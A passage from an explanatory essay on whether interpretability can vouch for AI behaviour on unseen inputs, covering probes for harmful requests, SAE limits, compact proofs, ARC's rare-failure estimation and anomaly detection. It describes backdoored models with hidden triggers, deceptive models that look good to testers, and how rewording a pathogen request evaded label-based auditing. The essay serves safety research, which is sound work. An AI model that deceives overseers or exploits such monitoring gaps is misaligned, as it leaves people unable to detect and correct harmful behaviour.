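The advantage was smaller on the exam, which covers subjects from law to algebra. Its questions share little beyond their format, so the researchers knew only a small part of the mechanism.

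Unlike the theory of longer inputs, this method can't identify which prompts will cause trouble without first running the model on each one, and then again for every familiar prompt used in the comparison. It also predicts only whether an answer is correct, and only for tasks where the researchers already know what a correct answer is.

### Simplifications that stop fitting

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found explanations that fitted a network almost perfectly until the data changed. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. The right closing bracket is the one that matches the most recent bracket still open. The first layer seems to compute how deeply each position is nested, and the second uses that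 depth to find the open bracket.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. They kept only the main directions of variation in the vectors that determine attention, replaced each vector with the nearest of a set of typical ones, or gave all the attention to the bracket with the highest score. In each case they ran the network with the simplified attention and compared its predictions with the original network's.

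A simplified network that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. It often disagreed with the original on new structures, where the original was still almost perfect. Replacing vectors with typical ones caused a similar problem. Giving all the attention to one bracket matched the original well except on strings nested deeper than any in training. The original got about 75% of the predictions on those strings right, and the simplified version did slightly better.

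Describing the network by a set of typical vectors, which is a kind of catalog, made it look less capable than it was. It looked slightly more capable than it was when described by "attend only to the best match", which is close to a rule. This is only one small kind of network, so the difference may not reflect a general pattern.

The first simplification can discard a direction that the network needs. Suppose the vectors vary along two directions, with 99 times as much variance along one as along the other. Keeping only the larger direction preserves 99% of the variance. But if the network needs the smaller one only for structures that are missing from the sample, the simplification will fail on those structures. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. The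 network still identified the easy feature perfectly when only two directions were kept, but it was at chance on the hard one until at least four were kept.

Friedman and colleagues saw the same problem in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions were less faithful on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps tended to be wider where a prediction depended on using one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, than where many nearby clues helped. Precise predictions like bracket matching also seem the best suited to explanation by rules.

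### SAE latents against plain probes

In the most thorough test of catalogs, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with 9 billion weights, to detect harmful requests from users. They expected SAE latents to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that can use every number in the activation.

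The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the out-of-distribution test had 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals, and the test used different jailbreaks from the training set. Both sets also had harmless requests built from harmful text. For example, a user might ask how many words the text contains in a training prompt, and might ask for synonyms of its key words in a test prompt.

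The results were the opposite of what Smith and colleagues expected:

- Plain linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts.
- A probe using one latent could not even fit the training data.
- Probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The comparison is slightly biased towards the plain probes. The SAE latents had exposed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, and the researchers removed these before training the final probes. The plain probes might otherwise have learned these differences. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research lower priority partly because of these results and similar ones from other groups.

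*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar result for eight other datasets, with 300 altered test examples each. The changes included translating the text and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. A plain probe generally did better than a probe built from an SAE with about 131,000 latents. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

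*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found more mixed results when testing whether a model recognises unanswerable questions. The best autoencoder latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 on familiar data, compared with 0.9 for plain probes. A few latents matched the plain probe on one new dataset, but the latents and the probe both did much worse on another.

Plain probes can also fail badly on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts. They were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new data, depending on the model and dataset. The near-perfect results at Google DeepMind therefore may not extend to other shifts in the data.

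Changing the model can affect a probe less than changing the prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes for harmful requests from base models in four families to later models derived from them. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

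Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the negative results for SAEs all come from tasks where someone names the concept in advance. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activation, so using it is likely to improve a probe for a known concept very little. A list of latents is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, as with the accidental differences that Smith and colleagues found. Once someone has used the list to identify a concept, a plain probe may detect it better in new data.

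### Neurons for detection and auditing

If labelled examples cause the problem, one option is to do without them. In the second part of their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons in open-weight models that could detect harmful text without any training. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and what they add to the model's output.

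These detectors can't overfit a set of labelled prompts because they aren't trained on any, but trained classifiers usually did better. The neurons' descriptions still depend on data, because they are based on whichever passages in a chosen collection of text activate each neuron most. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which a neuron's explanation changed with the dataset.

The auditing experiments are closer to the problem of unseen behaviour. Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours through further training. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could test such a model for a long time without seeing anything wrong. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model helped find the hidden behaviour, and some of the methods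 used only the weights.

A catalog of neurons suits this task because further training leaves the list of entries unchanged, and Shone and Dunlap found that further training mostly reuses what the neurons already do. However, comparing the model before and after further training requires access to the original model, and would help less with a behaviour that the original already had.

### Was it the rules or the causal tests?

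The success with Llama could have come from having an algorithm or from finding the parts of the model that affect its answers. Some comparisons by Huang, Tao and colleagues help separate these possibilities. They trained the same kind of linear probe on the last token and on the causal variables they had found by swapping. On names in a new language, the probe scored 0.607 on the last token and 0.806 on the causal variables. The causal variables were better for six of the ten shifts and about equal for the other four. Since the probes had the same form, the improvement must have come from the part of the model they were trained on.

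The approach also worked on fact recall, where the "algorithm" is only a lookup table with an answer for each question. So causal testing can make a list more reliable too.

Passing a causal test on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold on new ones. Friedman and colleagues ran such a test by putting their simplified attention into the running network. The simplified version passed on familiar structures but failed on new ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues found that some variables in early layers had strong effects on the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computes these variables correctly even when it makes a mistake later.

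The predictions about longer inputs involved no interventions. They relied on the form of the explanation because, unlike a list of answers, a program that counts gives an answer for any length. However, the theory doesn't show what any particular network has learned, and a network whose training went badly could fail on a task even if a program for it exists.

Lost information is a likely reason that plain probes did better than SAE latents. When Smith and colleagues trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, it too did significantly worse on the new prompts, although it could use every number in the reconstruction. Causal testing can't explain the difference, because researchers fitted both the probes and the latents to labelled examples.

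## What would it take to vouch for behaviour nobody has seen?

Testing alone can only put an upper limit on how often a model fails. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate p, and testers run N independent trials without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN). It drops to 5% when pN reaches ln 20 ≈ 3, so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. After a million trials without a failure, that limit is about 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

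Even this promise holds only if people use the model on the same mix of inputs that the testers tried. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in 10 million test inputs. A million trials have about a 90% chance of missing it. If that kind makes up one in 1,000 inputs after release, a billion uses will produce about a million failures. An explanation of the network is attractive because it might cover inputs that no trial has reached.

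### Two safety arguments

The plan to check every feature in a catalog amounts to this argument:

1. The catalog includes every feature that can affect the network's output.
2. Each feature keeps its meaning on new inputs.
3. Features that are harmless separately are also harmless together.
4. Researchers have checked each feature and its role in the network's circuits, and none leads to the harmful behaviour.

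An argument from rules needs different premises:

1. The rules cover every way in which the network could produce the harmful behaviour.
2. Anything the rules leave unexplained can change the output by no more than a known amount.
3. Researchers can work out what the rules imply for every input that matters.
4. The implied outputs are safe by more than that amount.

If its premises are true, either argument shows that the network won't behave harmfully, even on inputs nobody has tried. Both also need a definition of harm precise enough to check. The third premise about rules may be hard to meet, because short rules, like those of chess, can take enormous work to apply.

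### Do the entries keep their meanings?

A catalog of neurons includes every neuron, so the argument depends on what the neurons mean and how they combine. A dictionary from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may also be incomplete. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a dictionary can match the network closely and still have no entry for an unsafe feature. A reconstruction error that stays large despite training is at least a sign that entries are missing.

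Ladner and Althoff also tested whether the same latents stay active when someone rewords a sentence. They used SAEs and transcoders for five small open models. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced every content word before the word under study, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. Then they compared the 20 most active latents before and after the change. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of latents in both sets by the number in either set. If 14 of the 20 latents appear in both sets, the score is 14/26 = 0.54.

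When one word was replaced with a synonym, the average score for SAEs ranged from 0.37 for GPT-2 to 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B. When the whole text was rephrased, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated latents labelled as being about pathogens, but after a small change in wording, the strongest latents were labelled as being about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the labels would have refused the original request and allowed the reworded one.

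These results don't show that the labels are wrong. Replacing a word with a synonym from a database can change a sentence's meaning, and the model predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word changes, so some of the latents may have changed because the model's computation did. But the safety argument holds only if the "pathogen" latent is active whenever the model is dealing with pathogens, and a reader of the catalog can't tell which rewordings will make it inactive.

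Ladner and Althoff went on to prove bounds on the SAE's error. They enclosed the activations from many rewordings of a sentence in one continuous region, and used a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, to find how large the error could be anywhere inside it. Training the SAE for this purpose reduced the bound at one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest latents that the latent would stay among the strongest. The regions they can handle are still too small to link the layers into a proof about the whole model.

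### Harmless features in harmful combinations

A feature for a bank's style of writing and a feature for asking someone to confirm a password are each harmless, but together they can produce a phishing email. This can happen even if the two features add perfectly inside the network, because the harm comes from the combined text. Evidence that features nearly add can therefore make combinations easier to predict, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

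If features also interact inside the network, the interactions need checking too. In an interview with Filan (2025) for episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, Jason Gross described a project that uses a crosscoder, an SAE trained on the activations of several layers at once. The project aims to prove how well a model performs by running each latent through the network once, instead of running every input. That works only if the latents don't affect each other much, so the proof has to bound the interaction between every pair.

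Checking every pair of latents takes roughly the square of the number of latents times the compute needed to run the model once. A dictionary of 34 million latents has about 580 trillion pairs. Adding up the largest error that each latent could cause would avoid checking pairs, but with 100 latents active at a time, Gross expects the total to be far too large to be useful. Checking pairs may also miss interactions among three or more latents, so Gross proposes to look for these and study them separately.

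### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross's project grew out of experiments on much smaller networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random starting weights. Each received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

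These networks put more attention on larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. Given 5, 12, 40 and 41, a network puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so 41 gets the highest score.

A proof in this study has two parts: a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that the result is valid for any weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies. One tries every input. Another uses the fact that attention only mixes information from each number, so a network that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. The program then only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The other 100 use more of the explanation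 to reduce the checking further.

| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy | Dimensions left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the rule for attention to group sequences | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

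The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation is right. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of them. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the simplified account of attention more closely. The parts that Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten were mostly parts they didn't understand, such as exactly how the network copies a number. This is good evidence that short proofs require understanding, at least for this task.

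Trying every input soon becomes impossible. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs. The shorter proofs grow much more slowly. They are also useful for safety because an incomplete explanation leads to a weak bound instead of a false one, whereas a catalog may be missing an entry without any sign of it.

These proofs concern average accuracy, but safety often depends on rare cases. Gross told Filan that the proofs are easy to adapt because they already divide the inputs into cases and find the worst result in each. One can give the dangerous cases more weight without changing the method, although the bound may get much worse.

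### When small errors add up

The main problem, which the table also shows, is that the proven accuracy drops from 99.92% to 31.6% as the proofs get shorter, although the networks are the same. The simplified account of attention leaves out small numbers that seem to have no pattern and hardly affect the output, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

Suppose 1,000 small errors, each of size 1, pass through a layer whose weights are all 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel, and each output has an error of about √1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3. In the worst case, they all add up, and the error is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. After four such layers, the typical error is 0.01 and the worst case is 10,000. Ruling out the worst case requires checking how the layers' weights fit together, and a short proof has to leave out most of that checking.

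Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single layer. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and when they simplified each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. Gross has suggested training networks further to suppress the useless noise, but some of the noise comes from circuits that do necessary work elsewhere.

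### Longer reach, weaker coverage

Later studies extended the method to other small networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add modulo 59 with the Pizza algorithm. Earlier researchers had checked what the MLP layer does by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

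Here φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron has its own value of φ and supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. The rectangles add up to approximately the right-hand side, which is highest for the correct answer c. Mathematicians already know how to bound the error of such a sum, so Yip and colleagues could get a useful bound on the layer's error in time proportional to its number of weights, without running it on all the inputs.

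Proofs can also help settle disagreements. Researchers had published two explanations of networks that learn to combine rearrangements of a set of objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third and tried to turn all three into proofs. For networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend grading explanations this way in general, since the tightness of the guarantee measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

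In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search image networks for circuits that provably agree with the whole network, within a set tolerance, on every input in a continuous region. They give the circuit and the network the same input and use a verifier to check whether the outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the image. But each region surrounds a known image, so a proof covers only inputs close to that image.

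### Why structure might matter more than entries

Yip and colleagues argue that a list of features may be unsuitable for worst-case guarantees unless it comes with an account of how the MLP layers compute one feature from another. Without that account, too much of the network's behaviour is free to vary, and a guarantee has to allow for all of it. On this view, a safety case should rest on the network's larger structure, much as an engineer can calculate the pressure in a gas tank from its temperature and volume without tracking any molecules.

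*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives another reason to distrust checking a network's parts separately. Any deception would depend on how neurons work together. No single neuron can be deceptive, so checking them one at a time would clear every model, including a deceptive one. The researcher wants to divide a network into simple parts that can't combine to cause harm.

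A high-level account of larger structure can miss rare failures, because they may depend on details it leaves out. A tank can have exactly the pressure that the engineer calculated and still burst at a bad weld. The account therefore needs a bound on the effect of those details, and in the experiments with small transformers, the shortest proofs bounded it poorly.

### Best guesses in place of proofs

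ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using heuristic explanations instead of proofs, mainly because it is very hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect it because the digits have no known pattern. Similarly, a heuristic explanation assumes that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and gives a best guess that is open to revision. For the networks that find the largest number, this method produced estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds.

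ARC compares heuristic explanations using surprise accounting, which resembles description length. The total surprise is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the number needed to account for what it leaves to chance. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight on/off inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, which would be very unlikely in a random circuit.

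| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits left to chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow one too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 results then has a surprise of log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78%. Including all the gates shows that one half always gives the opposite answer to the other, so the circuit calculates "X or not X". Only this last explanation is a proof, but the others already remove more than half of the surprise.

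ARC also applies surprise accounting to memorised facts. If no explanation has a lower total surprise than a lookup table, the lookup table is good enough. Rules therefore don't automatically score better than a list of features, and for some parts of a network the list may score better.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

ARC wants such explanations mainly to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

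The estimate in this example is so low mainly because it assumes that the conditions are independent. Suppose instead that whenever the first condition holds, each of the other two holds half the time, independently of each other. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × ¼, or one in 4 million, which is 250 billion times the estimate. Overlooking a connection between the conditions would be disastrous, and a deceptive model might contain one.

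ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the network's structure and never assumes that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested so far, but what is known of its structure suggests an average of 0. A tester would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs but infer nothing from them about the rest until someone gave a structural reason for the 1s.

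The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this caution needn't reduce accuracy. Under this conjecture, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation, if it is given a suitable explanation no longer than the network's weights (up to a constant factor). If the estimator had to answer only one question, the explanation could just state the answer, so ARC requires it to handle a range of related questions. The explanation could be as large as the network and as hard for people to read, as long as an algorithm can use it.

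### Results for random networks

The best evidence so far comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average outputs of networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. For example, if the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Estimating this average from ten thousand samples would give a typical error of about 0.006. Wu and colleagues similarly calculate averages, correlations and more complex statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, until they reach the output.

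In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, their best methods had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers of the same width, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller than with sampling. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Spreading the samples more evenly improved sampling by at most about a factor of 10.

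The advantage was larger for rare events. If an event has probability p, an estimate from N samples has a typical error of about √(p/N), while guessing zero has an error of p. Once p is below 1/N, guessing zero is better. Wu and colleagues used about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples would take. Their method's relative error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer than 1/N, or about one in 570,000. It beat the other methods they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/N.

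ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar results for other random problems, including some from logic and matrix algebra. ARC's researchers had earlier worked more directly on rare outputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that work, reports that methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling, but the team has since moved to simpler networks.

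### From random networks to trained ones

Wu and colleagues say that their methods have good guarantees only for random networks, but a network's dangerous behaviour would presumably come from something it has learned. To handle trained networks, they expect to need a record of how training changed the weights. They trained a small network using their estimates in place of samples, and this worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

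*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why a network's finished weights may not be enough to vouch for its behaviour. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, nobody could efficiently recover a catalog of its features or the rules that produce them from its weights. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would do this, but a guarantee against the worst case has to cover it. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

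The form of that record is still unclear. Using AlphaZero as an example, the researcher suggests supplementing the short program that trained the network with a series of longer programs that run faster. ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of this kind, and the researcher writes that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". For practice, ARC has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each that nobody has interpreted.

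Estimates of a model's behaviour also depend on what people will ask it. Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how many users will want help with homework, so ARC accepts ordinary sampling for estimating what users ask. ARC reasons that training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped the users to do so. If the users change, the estimate has to change too.

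Wu and colleagues say that if the matching sampling principle holds, one should be able to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the programs' strategies. They call the conjecture bold. The argument from rules most obviously lacks a practical way to get from rules to results. The conjecture would supply one, but no such method exists yet for any trained chess program.

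### The right answer for the wrong reason

ARC has also proposed a way to catch harmful behaviour without predicting it. The main example in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is an AI model that predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will still be there. If a robber plans to replace the diamond with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason.

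The proposal is to find an explanation for the normal cases, then check whether it also accounts for the output on each new input, and raise an alarm if it doesn't. This wouldn't require a list of dangerous features or a description of the danger. It might catch a model that gave honest answers during training only because that served some other goal, since its first dishonest answer would come from a different mechanism.

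ARC suggested a test on models with backdoors, in which the detector has to detect the trigger when it arrives. This should be much easier than finding the trigger in advance. A more natural test uses a model that says yes when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. The detector would learn from cases where the model relied on the first statement, and would then have to detect when it relied on the second.

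That example also points to a difficulty, because a new reason can be innocent. A detector that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar mechanism might go off constantly once people used the model for new things. ARC also acknowledges that an alarm may come too late if a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

The larger obstacle is that nobody has defined "the same reason" precisely. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models do well in normal cases.
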